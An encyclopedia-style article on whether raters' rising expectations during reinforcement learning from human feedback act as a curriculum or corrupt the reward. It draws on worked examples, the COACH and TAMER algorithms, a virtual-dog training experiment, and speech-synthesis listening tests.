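# Rising rater expectations during training: useful curriculum or inconsistent reward

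## How a rater's standard can rise during training, and why it is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a language model, on people's judgments of its behaviour. A person, called the rater, scores what the agent does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good work more easily than they can define it. It also depends on the rater applying roughly the same standard throughout training, but raters often expect more as the agent improves. Some researchers regard this as a natural curriculum, in which the lessons get harder as the agent learns. Others regard it as a fault in the measurement, which can give a low score to behaviour that scored well a week earlier.

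### How an agent learns from ratings

An agent's policy is its current rule for choosing actions or outputs, which assigns a probability to each. A robot's actions are movements. For a language model, each action is the next fragment of text, which the model picks based on the user's request and the text it has written so far (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*).

Training begins with the agent producing some outputs, which raters then score or compare. These judgments have to become a reward, the number that the learning algorithm tries to maximize. In some robot experiments, the person's button press is the reward. Language models produce far too much text for that, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model then scores new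 outputs in the raters' place. The algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy, roughly by raising the probability of outputs that did better than the agent's current average and lowering the probability of those that did worse. An output's advantage is its reward minus that average.

The updated agent produces new outputs, people rate those, and another training round begins. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that in production systems this process is "rarely a single pass". Meta's report on its language model, *Llama 2* (2023), describes collecting more than a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with improved versions of the model supplying the answers as the work went on. Raters in such a project may spend weeks judging an agent that keeps improving, which is enough time for their idea of an acceptable answer to change.

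### Rating as quality minus standard

A very simple model is enough to state the dispute:

rating = quality − standard

The standard, written *s*, is the level of quality the rater currently treats as neutral. Work above it gets a positive rating and work below it a negative one. Real ratings also contain noise, and nobody observes quality or the standard separately, only the difference between them.

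Suppose an agent writes three drafts of the same notice, of quality 3, 5 and 7, and a rater sees the same three drafts in three successive rounds. Over those rounds, the rater's standard rises from 2 to 4 to 6.

| Standard | Weak draft (quality 3) | Middle draft (quality 5) | Strong draft (quality 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

The middle draft goes from +3 to +1 to −1 without a word of it changing.

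The table shows a level shift, in which every score moved by the same amount and the order of the drafts and the gaps between them stayed the same. Many learning algorithms are unaffected by such a shift. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a program that repeatedly chooses among ten options and compares each reward with a running average of past rewards. Raising the options' average reward from zero to four made no difference to its learning, because the running average rose immediately. Comparisons are also unaffected. If the rater says only which of two drafts is better, the standard cancels out, because (7 − *s*) − (5 − *s*) is 2 for any value of *s*. The formula that reward models commonly use converts that difference of 2 into an 88% chance that the rater prefers the strong draft, and the result is the same in every row of the table.

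Rising expectations affect yes-or-no ratings differently, by raising the pass mark, the quality a draft needs to get a yes. With the pass mark at 2, all three drafts get a yes. At 4 the weak draft fails, and at 6 only the strong draft passes. Moving the mark never reverses the order of the drafts, but it changes which drafts receive different ratings.

It is more serious when the rater changes which qualities count and how much. Suppose quality was at first the plain average of accuracy and readability, and the middle draft earned 8 for accuracy and 2 for readability while the strong draft earned 5 and 9. The averages are 5 and 7, as before. After reading many fluent mistakes, the rater starts to give accuracy four-fifths of the weight. The middle draft now scores 6.8 and the strong draft 5.8, so their ranking reverses. Neither subtracting an average nor asking for comparisons corrects this,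 because the rater now prefers the middle draft.

Much of the disagreement about rising expectations arises because people do not always say which of these changes they mean.

### The case for letting the standard rise

A ratchet here is a standard that rises when performance rises and does not fall back. The argument for using one is that an improving agent's outputs will eventually all meet a fixed standard, after which passing no longer helps identify which ones to imitate.

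One common training method draws several outputs for the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get that output's advantage. Bista gives the formula in a chapter on reasoning models. Suppose a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. With the pass mark at 2, all three drafts earn 1, so their advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the round, even though some drafts are better than others. With the mark at 4, the advantages are about −1.4, +0.7 and +0.7, so training discourages the weak draft. With the mark at 6, they are about −0.7, −0.7 and +1.4, so training favors only the strong draft. On this account, the agent still has something to learn because the rater asks for more.

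The argument holds for yes-or-no ratings, and for any scale on which good outputs have begun to reach the maximum score. It does not hold for the numerical ratings in the table, because the same formula gives advantages of −1.2, 0 and +1.2 for every row. A fixed standard of 2 therefore separates the drafts exactly as well as a standard of 6, and making the rater stricter does not improve the separation.

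Good outputs can also become hard to tell apart when raters don't use a pass mark. Meta's raters compared pairs of answers and could say how much better one was. *Llama 2* reports that as the model improved, the share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly different, or were unsure about, rose dramatically, while clear preferences became rarer. Greater strictness would not have helped these raters, because it lowers the rating of both answers alike. They needed to notice finer differences, but a rater who starts to weigh details that did not matter before is starting to change the criteria. So raising the standard may be most useful when it is hardest to limit the change to a harmless, uniform increase in strictness.

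### The case that a moving standard corrupts the reward

The opposing argument is that a learning algorithm receives ratings but has no access to the standard behind them. If ratings of the agent's notices fall from +3 to +1, the notices may have dropped from quality 5 to quality 3 under an unchanged standard of 2, or their quality may still be 5 while the standard has risen to 4. The agent ought to return to its earlier behavior in the first case and carry on in the second, but it can't tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone.

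Pooling ratings from different dates also causes trouble, even when the standard has undergone only a pure level shift. The middle draft got +3 in the first round, and the strong draft got +1 in the third. A reward model fitted to both rounds, with no record of when each rating was made, may learn to score the middle draft above the strong one, even though the order within each round was right.

A changing standard matters because the usual method, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out, assumes that a single human reward function underlies all the feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what follows if that assumption fails. They study raters whose judgment shifts under stress, but their reasoning applies more generally. If a rater judges differently in different conditions, the reward model learns a blend of those judgments. Independent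 fluctuations centred on a stable preference act like ordinary noise, and their effect fades as the data grow. A persistent shift in one direction does not average out, so more data will not remove the effect of a standard that only rises.

Their paper gives only limited support to the complaint about strictness. It offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but reports no experiment, and its formulas concern comparisons between two answers. A change that lowers both answers' scores equally doesn't affect the comparison, as with the drafts, so for this kind of data the blend does harm only if the rater's criteria have changed.

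Some evidence suggests that inconsistency in ratings is more than harmless noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe a 2011 system by Pilarski and co-workers that used a trainer's feedback of +0.5 or −0.5 as the reward. The system learned useful behaviour while the feedback was consistent, but the behaviour got worse when the feedback became less consistent. Neither finding isolates the effect of a standard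 that rises steadily with performance, but they do show that a developer cannot count on errors in human ratings to cancel out.

### What "penalizing" can mean

Critics of rising standards often say that raters end up penalizing what they used to reward. This can mean that an output's score falls, as the middle draft's did when it went from +3 to +1; that the score turns negative, as it did at −1; or that training makes the output less likely. Only the last is an effect on the agent, since a lower or negative score has so far changed only the rater's records.

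A draft's score and its probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose an early agent writes the weak draft 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and is rated by the severe rater whose standard is 6. Its average rating is −2.4. The middle draft's score of −1 is 1.4 above that average, so an algorithm that uses advantages makes that draft more likely despite its negative score.

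If the standard instead stays at 2 throughout training, the middle draft's rating stays at +3. For the early agent the average is 1.6, so the middle draft again has an advantage of +1.4. Once the agent has improved, it writes the strong draft 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The average is then 4.4 and the middle draft's advantage is −1.4, so training discourages the middle draft even though the rater still scores it +3. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, likewise prove that, among three actions of fixed value, the middling action's advantage is positive while the agent habitually takes the worst action and negative once it habitually takes the best. When an agent stops producing something that once earned praise, this therefore doesn't prove that a rater's standard has changed, because often the agent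 has simply improved.

An algorithm that uses each rating directly, without comparing it to an average, is more sensitive to a rise in the rater's standard. A rating of −1 immediately makes a draft less likely, even if everything else the agent can write is worse. If the higher standard lowers every rating by the same amount, the effect cancels over many ratings, provided the rated outputs come from the current policy. But an agent that learns from a short session with one person may not get enough ratings for that to happen.

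### Fault or teaching method

Textbook advice tends to treat a shift in a rater's standard as a defect. Bista lists "annotator drift" (annotators are people who label or rate data) as a common source of error in preference data, alongside biases such as a liking for long answers. The recommended remedies are periodic audits and calibration tasks, which check raters against agreed examples. In the typical six-week commercial data contract that Lambert describes, the first weeks are also partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert lists as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences.

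Some drift deserves this treatment. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) draws on records of people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. One of them was nearly perfect for about the first 120 images, then deteriorated sharply, and passed only 6 of the 10 attention checks. This person had apparently stopped paying attention, not raised their standard, and an audit that caught the change would have improved the data.

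MacGlashan and colleagues, working on robots, take nearly the opposite view of feedback that changes with the learner's behaviour. They consider it useful to praise a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and criticise it once the agent does better, because the learner then always has a direction to go in. Holding such a trainer to the first day's scores through calibration would remove the information the trainer meant to convey. They propose changing the algorithm instead, so that it treats a rating as an advantage (a judgment relative to what the agent currently does) rather than as the usual fixed reward.

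*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods whose rewards change during training. Bahrpeyma accepts that learning from human trainers can become unstable because algorithms treat ratings relative to the agent's current ability as if they were fixed rewards, but considers it an open question whether this also explains instability elsewhere. Bahrpeyma also notes that refreshing a reward model with new judgments keeps it accurate on the agent's current outputs but gives the agent a moving objective.

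## A virtual dog and a robot: the same action rewarded and later punished

The main evidence that trainers judge a learner against its own recent behaviour comes from an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog. Earlier algorithms treated the rating for a given step in a given place as the same whatever the learner had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people who had formed different impressions of the dog to rate the same step.

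### One step, three histories

They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to train the dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told them that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them what each looked like. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog detoured around it, moving left and then up, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided it. After every step, the participant moved a slider labeled with punishments (scolding, a mild electric shock) and rewards (praise, treats). The researchers coded its position from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

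Each participant watched the dog make the trip three times. The dog did not learn, because the researchers had programmed all three trips in advance. The first two were both bad, both alright or both good, depending on the participant's group. The third was alright in every group, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step.

| Group | First two trips | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
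|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

The three groups scored the same step significantly differently (p < 0.01), which suggests that people weren't rating it on its quality alone. People who had watched the dog trample the green tended to reward the detour, while people who had seen it do as well or better tended to punish it. These ratings would be contradictory in an algorithm designed for one true score per action.

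### How far this supports a rising standard

The numbers in the table do not fit well with a standard that rises with the dog's performance. Such a standard would have been highest in the degrading group, which had watched the good dog. Every group rated the same step, so under the equation rating = quality − standard, any difference in their ratings reflects a difference in their standards. The steady group's standard was about 28 points higher than the improving group's, while the degrading group's was only about 21 points higher. In pairwise comparisons, the improving group differed statistically from the other two, but the steady and degrading groups did not differ from each other.

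The steady group's ratings also don't fit the idea that people judged the dog purely against its usual behaviour. If they had, a dog that did what it always did should have earned about zero, but it earned −18.3, clearly below zero. Perhaps these participants compared the detour with the shortest route, because the researchers had asked them to teach that route. The dog had also ignored their ratings of the same detour on two earlier trips, so some of the punishment may have been for not listening. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

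The evidence that the improving group's ratings were positive is weaker than the plus sign in the first row suggests. For that group the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for ratings above zero, and the result was just significant, at about p = 0.04. A two-sided test would have given about 0.09. The evidence that this group's ratings differed from those of the other two groups is much stronger.

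Each person belonged to only one group, so the experiment could not show whether any individual's standard changed. It did show that people give extra credit for a visible improvement, enough to turn a punishment into something near a reward. The experiment did not test whether the same person would praise the detour at first and punish it after the dog had mastered it, though that is a natural extrapolation.

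### A chat agent whose rewards fell as it learned

Older work gave evidence that feedback changes as a learner improves. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to talk. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, changing the subject, or starting a "roll call", a word game in which others chime in if they agree. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands. Hugging or spanking it also counted as feedback, but with less weight.

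Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Its average reward fell over the five months, which is failure by the usual measure of reinforcement learning, but it had clearly learned what its most dedicated trainers liked. One of them, User M, gave feedback 594 times and strongly preferred roll calls. Two of the nine actions were kinds of roll call, and Cobot's policy for User M started one with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for an agent picking at random.

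Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling average. One is that tastes drift. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. This need not involve higher expectations in the sense used here, because a joke really is worth less the twentieth time. The other is that satisfied users stop giving feedback. User M and another keen trainer, User S, both gave feedback less often as Cobot came to suit them.

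Judging by the records, the main cause was probably silence rather than growing severity. If users had only become stricter, they should have replaced rewards with punishments, and the total amount of feedback, ignoring its sign, could have stayed high, but it fell too. Users can fall silent from boredom or tiredness as easily as from satisfaction, though, and MacGlashan and colleagues concede that fatigue could explain why trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback over time. They therefore needed the experiment with the virtual dog. Its three short trips left trainers little time to get tired, and tiredness would not make one group reward a step that another group punished.

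Trainers also differ in what they mean by silence. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mainly punished. In another experiment, the researchers changed what trainers meant by silence just by changing the instructions. An algorithm that treats every silence as satisfaction, or as a score of zero, will misinterpret some trainers.

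### Three teaching strategies and the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts, who study how rewards and punishments shape what people and animals do, teach trainers to vary their feedback on purpose. They discuss three strategies:

- **Diminishing returns:** the trainer gradually gives less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. This saves effort, and the trainer never has to announce that training is over.
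- **Differential feedback:** the trainer gives larger rewards or punishments for larger changes in behaviour, which tells the learner what matters most.
- **Policy shaping:** the trainer rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better.

The advantage, which so far has meant an output's reward minus the agent's average, produces all three patterns. For tasks with several steps, its definition is

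A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the agent's current situation (not the rater's standard, which unfortunately has the same letter) and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its current policy afterwards. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows the policy from the start, which makes V the average of the Q values weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

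The three drafts from the earlier example, with qualities of 3, 5 and 7, show how this works. Writing a draft is a one-step task, so Q is the draft's quality. Suppose an agent writes the weak, middle and strong drafts with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 early in training, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 later.

A common kind of policy, the softmax policy, keeps a preference number for each draft and turns these numbers into probabilities. For such a policy, the expected push on a draft's preference is its probability multiplied by its advantage:

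| Agent | Average quality | Middle draft's advantage | Expected push on the middle draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.0 | +1.0 | 0.3 × 1.0 = +0.30 |
| Later | 6.2 | −1.2 | 0.2 × −1.2 = −0.24 |

As before, training first encourages the middle draft and then discourages it, even without a rising standard. A rater who held the standard at 2 throughout would have scored the middle draft +3 both times, and a rater who reported exact advantages would have scored it +1.0 and then −1.2. On average, both would have taught the agent the same thing. So if an agent was rewarded for something and later penalized for it, that doesn't prove its training signal was corrupt.

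The same numbers also illustrate the other two strategies, diminishing returns and differential feedback. Returns diminish because the strong draft's advantage falls from +3.0 for the early agent to +0.8 for the later one, and it would reach zero if the agent wrote only strong drafts. The feedback is differential because the early agent's strong draft earns three times as much as its middle draft.

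Advantages are differences from an average, so under the current policy they always average zero. If a trainer gave perfect advantage feedback, the average rating would stay at zero throughout training, however much the agent improved. Cobot's falling average rating was a poor measure of its learning, and a steady average would have been a poor measure too.

### Why the standard drops out on average

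The two raters above teach the same lesson because of a general property of policy-gradient algorithms, a family that adjusts the policy directly in whichever direction should raise expected reward. After the agent takes an action a and receives feedback f(a), such an algorithm moves the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

f(a) × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change that makes it more likely. To find the expected update, one weights this by how often the agent takes each action and adds up:

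expected update = Σ π(a) f(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ f(a) ∇π(a)

The second step uses the fact that π(a) ∇ log π(a) equals ∇π(a). Now suppose the rater subtracts the same amount b from every score. The expected update changes by

−b Σ ∇π(a) = −b ∇ Σ π(a) = −b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to 1, so one action can become more likely only if others become less likely. An amount common to all the actions pushes them all equally, so it has no overall effect.

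The amount b may depend on the situation, the date, and how well the agent has been doing, but not on the action. A level shift meets this condition, but changed criteria do not. The dog experiment can't show which of the two occurred, because it compared ratings for only a single step. The steady group's low rating would do no harm on average if it came from a general dissatisfaction that would have lowered the rating of every possible step by the same amount. But if those participants had come to dislike detours in particular, the update would change.

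The cancellation also holds only for averages, and a single update can go the wrong way. Take a very severe rater with a standard of 8, who scores the three drafts −5, −3 and −1. The early agent happens to write the strong draft, the best it can do, and gets −1. Leaving aside the learning rate, which scales every update, this lowers the strong draft's preference by 0.9. The draft recovers only because its rivals do worse. Each −5 for a weak draft raises the strong draft's preference by 0.5, and each −3 for a middle draft raises it by 0.3. Weighted by how often each draft turns up, the expected change is

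(0.1 × −0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.3) = +0.30

which is what the strong draft's advantage predicts, 0.1 × 3.0. In a session with only a dozen ratings, though, an unlucky order can teach the agent to avoid its best work.

### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) on this mathematics. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each action went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a human trainer and uses their ratings directly to update the policy, without storing estimates of each action's value. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative rating makes it less likely, and the policy stays the same if the trainer gives no rating.

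The main alternative was TAMER (training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008. TAMER learns to predict the rating each action will get, by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings it receives, and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this assumes that the trainer rates each action against a fixed ideal, regardless of what the learner currently does. If a trainer rates an action lower because the learner has mastered it, TAMER lowers its predicted rating as if the action had become worse.

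MacGlashan and colleagues first compared the two using simulated trainers on an 8 × 5 grid like the dog's. They also tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and ran each algorithm with each trainer 99 times.

| What the simulated trainer gave | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal, penalties on bad squares | Learned well | Could fail | Poor until feedback could also credit earlier steps |
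| A fixed score for each action | Failed | Did best | Did nearly as well |
| The exact advantage | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs did badly even after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The bottom row matters most for rising expectations, because a trainer giving advantage feedback praises a mediocre action early and punishes it later. With that feedback, TAMER's typical run became roughly comparable to COACH's after about ten attempts, but more than a quarter of TAMER's runs failed entirely. The simulated trainer knew the agent's policy exactly, whereas human trainers have to guess it from what they see.

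The researchers then tested a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a movement from its camera image every 33 milliseconds. A trainer used a game controller to give it feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built from simpler parts. The robot tended to forget earlier lessons under TAMER, so the trainer had to repeat old feedback after teaching something new.

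They suspected that the cause was the way TAMER stored ratings, and they designed a test to show it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into one large score. Next the trainer taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward, it responded by moving forward.

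Praise can lead a robot trained with TAMER to drop the action that was praised. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with both objects in view TAMER predicts a rating of 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward. The robot stays and receives +1. Because this rating is lower than predicted, TAMER moves its prediction for staying halfway toward it, from 5 to 3. Moving forward, still at 4, now has the higher predicted rating, so the robot switches to it even though the trainer approved of staying, only more mildly than before. COACH avoids this problem because any positive rating strengthens the action it follows.

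The same thing can happen whenever a trainer's standard rises and the algorithm stores ratings. The action the agent currently favours gets new, lower ratings, while the alternatives keep the higher ratings they earned under the old standard, even though the trainer hasn't changed their mind about which action is better. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) likewise attributes TAMER's forgetting to ratings that vary between similar situations, which TAMER's prediction method handles too rigidly.

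The robot results need some caution. The trainer was a co-author who deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, the style COACH was built for. The results describe what the robot did, without repeated trials or error rates, and the unlearning test was constructed to make TAMER fail. Another of TAMER's failures was unrelated to standards, because it happened on a behaviour that required rewarding a long series of past actions at once, which TAMER could not do. The unlearning test proves that the fault is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary trainers would run into it.

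COACH's guarantee also holds only if the feedback matches the advantage on average, give or take an amount that doesn't depend on the action. The algorithm then converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But the advantage depends on the learner's policy, which in practice the trainer can only estimate by watching. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) identifies another problem. Many tasks count later rewards for less than earlier ones, but COACH gives updates at every step the same weight, so it can settle on an inferior policy. The paper corrects the weighting and proves that the new version converges whether the trainer gives plain rewards, gives a 1 for each correct action and a 0 otherwise, or reports advantages. A developer who uses it therefore doesn't need to know which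 kind of feedback the trainer will choose. The proofs do assume that the trainer sticks to one kind, and the people who rated the dog followed none of the three cleanly.

### Deep COACH and a pass mark that follows the agent

The original COACH relied on hand-designed image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced these with a neural network and trained agents in the video game Minecraft from raw images. Their version, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback. Most of the feedback was punishment given near the start, and the trainers gave almost none once the agent behaved correctly.

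Arumugam and colleagues take this tapering as a sign that the feedback depended on the agent's policy. The tapering is weak evidence for that, because feedback to Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, also declined. Deep TAMER learned to reach the block reliably, but on the patrol it kept stopping. In some trials it forgot the task and never recovered, whereas Deep COACH's lapses were usually brief. The trainers were again two of the authors, who leave tests with ordinary users to future work.

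Deep COACH's trainers could give only +1, −1 or nothing, and this changes the effect of a rising standard. Suppose a trainer gives each of the three drafts only the sign of its advantage. For the early agent, whose average quality is 4.0, the weak draft gets −1 and the other two get +1. For the later agent, whose average is 6.2, only the strong draft still gets +1. The trainer's pass mark in effect follows the agent's average, much as it does by explicit rule in percentile schedules. If the mark had stayed at 4.0, the middle draft would still get the same +1 as the strong one, and the expected push on it would be slightly positive (+0.04) instead of the −0.28 it gets with the higher mark.

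Deep COACH also departs from the theory in two ways. It stores past feedback and reuses it for later updates, so a +1 from the first minute could keep encouraging a mediocre action after the trainer's standard has risen. The algorithm corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take the action, but not for changes in the trainer's standard. The agent also always takes the action it currently considers best, because the trainers found random behaviour hard to judge. The proof that a common amount cancels requires actions drawn at random from the policy. If the agent only ever tries one action in a given situation, there are no ratings of other actions to cancel against, and a stricter trainer drives it away from whatever it is doing.

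### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) later analysed a larger set of data, ratings from 50 people who each watched agents learn three visual games: a bowling game, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Its hypothesis, close to the one the dog experiment suggested, is that people reward an agent for exploring early on but later penalize the same behaviour because they expect the agent to head for the goal.

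To check this, they used a neural network to convert short clips of play into points on a map, with similar clips close together, and coloured each point by its rating. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, most clearly in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen read this as support for shifting expectations. But the colours don't show when the person gave each rating, so we can't tell from the maps whether the person's standard rose or just fluctuated, or whether the person wasn't paying attention. Clips that look alike may also deserve different ratings, if the agent was searching in one and lost in the other.

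Their remedy is more persuasive than their diagnosis. They assume that a person's standard hardly moves within five seconds, so they compare clips only within windows of that length. Each window contains ten ratings, which yield 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model trained on these comparisons provides the feedback after the person leaves. Any standard common to the whole window cancels out of the comparison, so the method removes slow level shifts without measuring them. They report that it clearly outperformed models trained on the raw scores, though the version based on a single person's ratings did so only when those ratings were of high quality. One would expect this result if standards had drifted, but it is not conclusive, because turning ten scores into 45 comparisons and discarding the close calls would also help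 with ordinary noise.

Their review of earlier work also contains a point against COACH's reading of feedback. GUIDE, the 2024 system whose data they used, treats people's ratings as ordinary rewards and adds them directly to the reward while people are watching. They credit it with superior performance on difficult visual tasks, so treating ratings as advantages is evidently not always necessary. They found a problem with GUIDE at the later stage, when a model fitted to the whole session's ratings replaced the person and stored scores from different moments were mixed.

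There has been less research on whether trainers can give advantage feedback at all. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which included the dog study, ended by proposing research into how people picture a learner's policy and how inaccurate that picture is. Eight years later, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observed that researchers had still paid little attention to whether users can tell if their feedback improved the agent, and set out to study this. This matters because trainers who miss an improvement will keep praising behavior the agent has already improved on, and they will become strict too soon if they imagine an improvement that didn't happen.

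*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collected ratings from eight people to test a new way of learning rewards, and found that the method worked well despite the variability of human feedback. But the participants rated a fixed set of recorded clips and never watched an agent improve, so the study can't show whether progress raises raters' expectations. A direct test would have the same people rate a learner over a long session, with some of its earliest behaviour mixed in near the end. The 2017 dog experiment came close to this by varying the dog's earlier behaviour while keeping the rated step the same. Neither *Pref-GUIDE* nor the 2026 rating study did this.

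## Speech listening tests: old voices lose a point beside better ones

The virtual dog's trainers had watched one learner do well or badly, but people who rate synthetic speech usually hear a series of unfamiliar voices in one sitting. The score they give each voice still depends heavily on the others in the test. Speech researchers can measure this directly by playing old recordings to new listeners.

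### The mean opinion score

The usual measure of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS). A listener hears a short sentence on its own and rates it from 1 (very bad, or completely unnatural) to 5, and researchers average the ratings over listeners and sentences. Listeners who judge naturalness normally get no definition of the word and no reference recording, according to King's *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). The measure became standard through the Blizzard Challenge, a series of evaluations begun in 2005 in which research teams build voices from the same recordings and one large listening test compares them.

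The organisers warned in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) that listeners adjust the five-point scale to the range of voices they hear, so scores are not absolute. Including recordings of a real person can fix the top of the scale, but what counts as a 2 or a 3 still depends on the other entries. When one team asked to withdraw after the test, the organisers hid its name but kept its scores in the results, because the other entries' scores were partly relative to them.

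### The voices of 2013, rated again

*Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) had listeners rate the best representative of each older synthesis technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern neural systems. The modern systems sounded more natural than the old ones but less natural than a human voice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

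The three old systems kept their order, but a difference between two of them that had been statistically significant in 2013 no longer was. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) take this as a sign that the better voices had pushed the older ones' scores closer together. One lost difference is weak evidence for that, since noise can also keep a difference from reaching significance.

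The scores may have fallen because people in 2022, after years of talking phones and speakers, expected more of any synthetic voice, or because the modern systems in the same test made the old ones sound worse. The follow-up study, *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation* (2024), replicated and extended the 2013 challenge in four experiments. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an account from ADAPT, the Irish research centre behind the work, the presence of either better or worse systems affected scores. Rising expectations in society at large would not produce that pattern.

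### 187 systems in one test

Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, had 304 listeners re-rate a much larger collection of 187 systems, counting the human recordings. The systems came from six Blizzard Challenges, three Voice Conversion Challenges (where the task is to make one speaker sound like another) and ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit. Each listener heard one sample from every system.

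Within each challenge, the new scores correlated with the original ones at between 0.91 and 0.99, but the scores themselves often changed a good deal. The typical difference between old and new ranged from 0.09 points for ESPnet to 0.77 for the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, which had a correlation of 0.96. Both figures are possible because adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change this kind of correlation. The new listeners largely agreed with the original ones about which systems were better, and by roughly how much relative to the rest, but they placed the whole group elsewhere on the scale.

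This test can't show that the mix of systems caused the shifts, because either of two other changes could have moved the scores. The listeners were native Japanese speakers judging English speech, and the researchers had reduced all the audio to the same sampling rate.

### Zooming in on the best voices

The 2023 study was designed to isolate the effect of the mix of systems in a test. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the 187 systems by their 2021 scores and kept roughly the top half, then repeated the cut three more times. They ran a new listening test on each of the four resulting sets, using the same recordings as before. Each listener heard between 176 and 186 samples, whichever test they took. Nobody could take part twice, so no one took a narrower test after hearing the weaker voices in a wider one.

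They were looking for range-equalizing bias, the tendency of listeners to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the samples are.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall from the 2021 score | Significant differences among the top 11 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (the 2021 test) | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 25 |

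In 2021, none of the top 11 systems received a rating of 1. When new listeners heard only those 11, many gave 1s to the worst of the group. High ratings were still more common than low ones, even in the smallest test, so the listeners kept some sense of how good the voices were in absolute terms.

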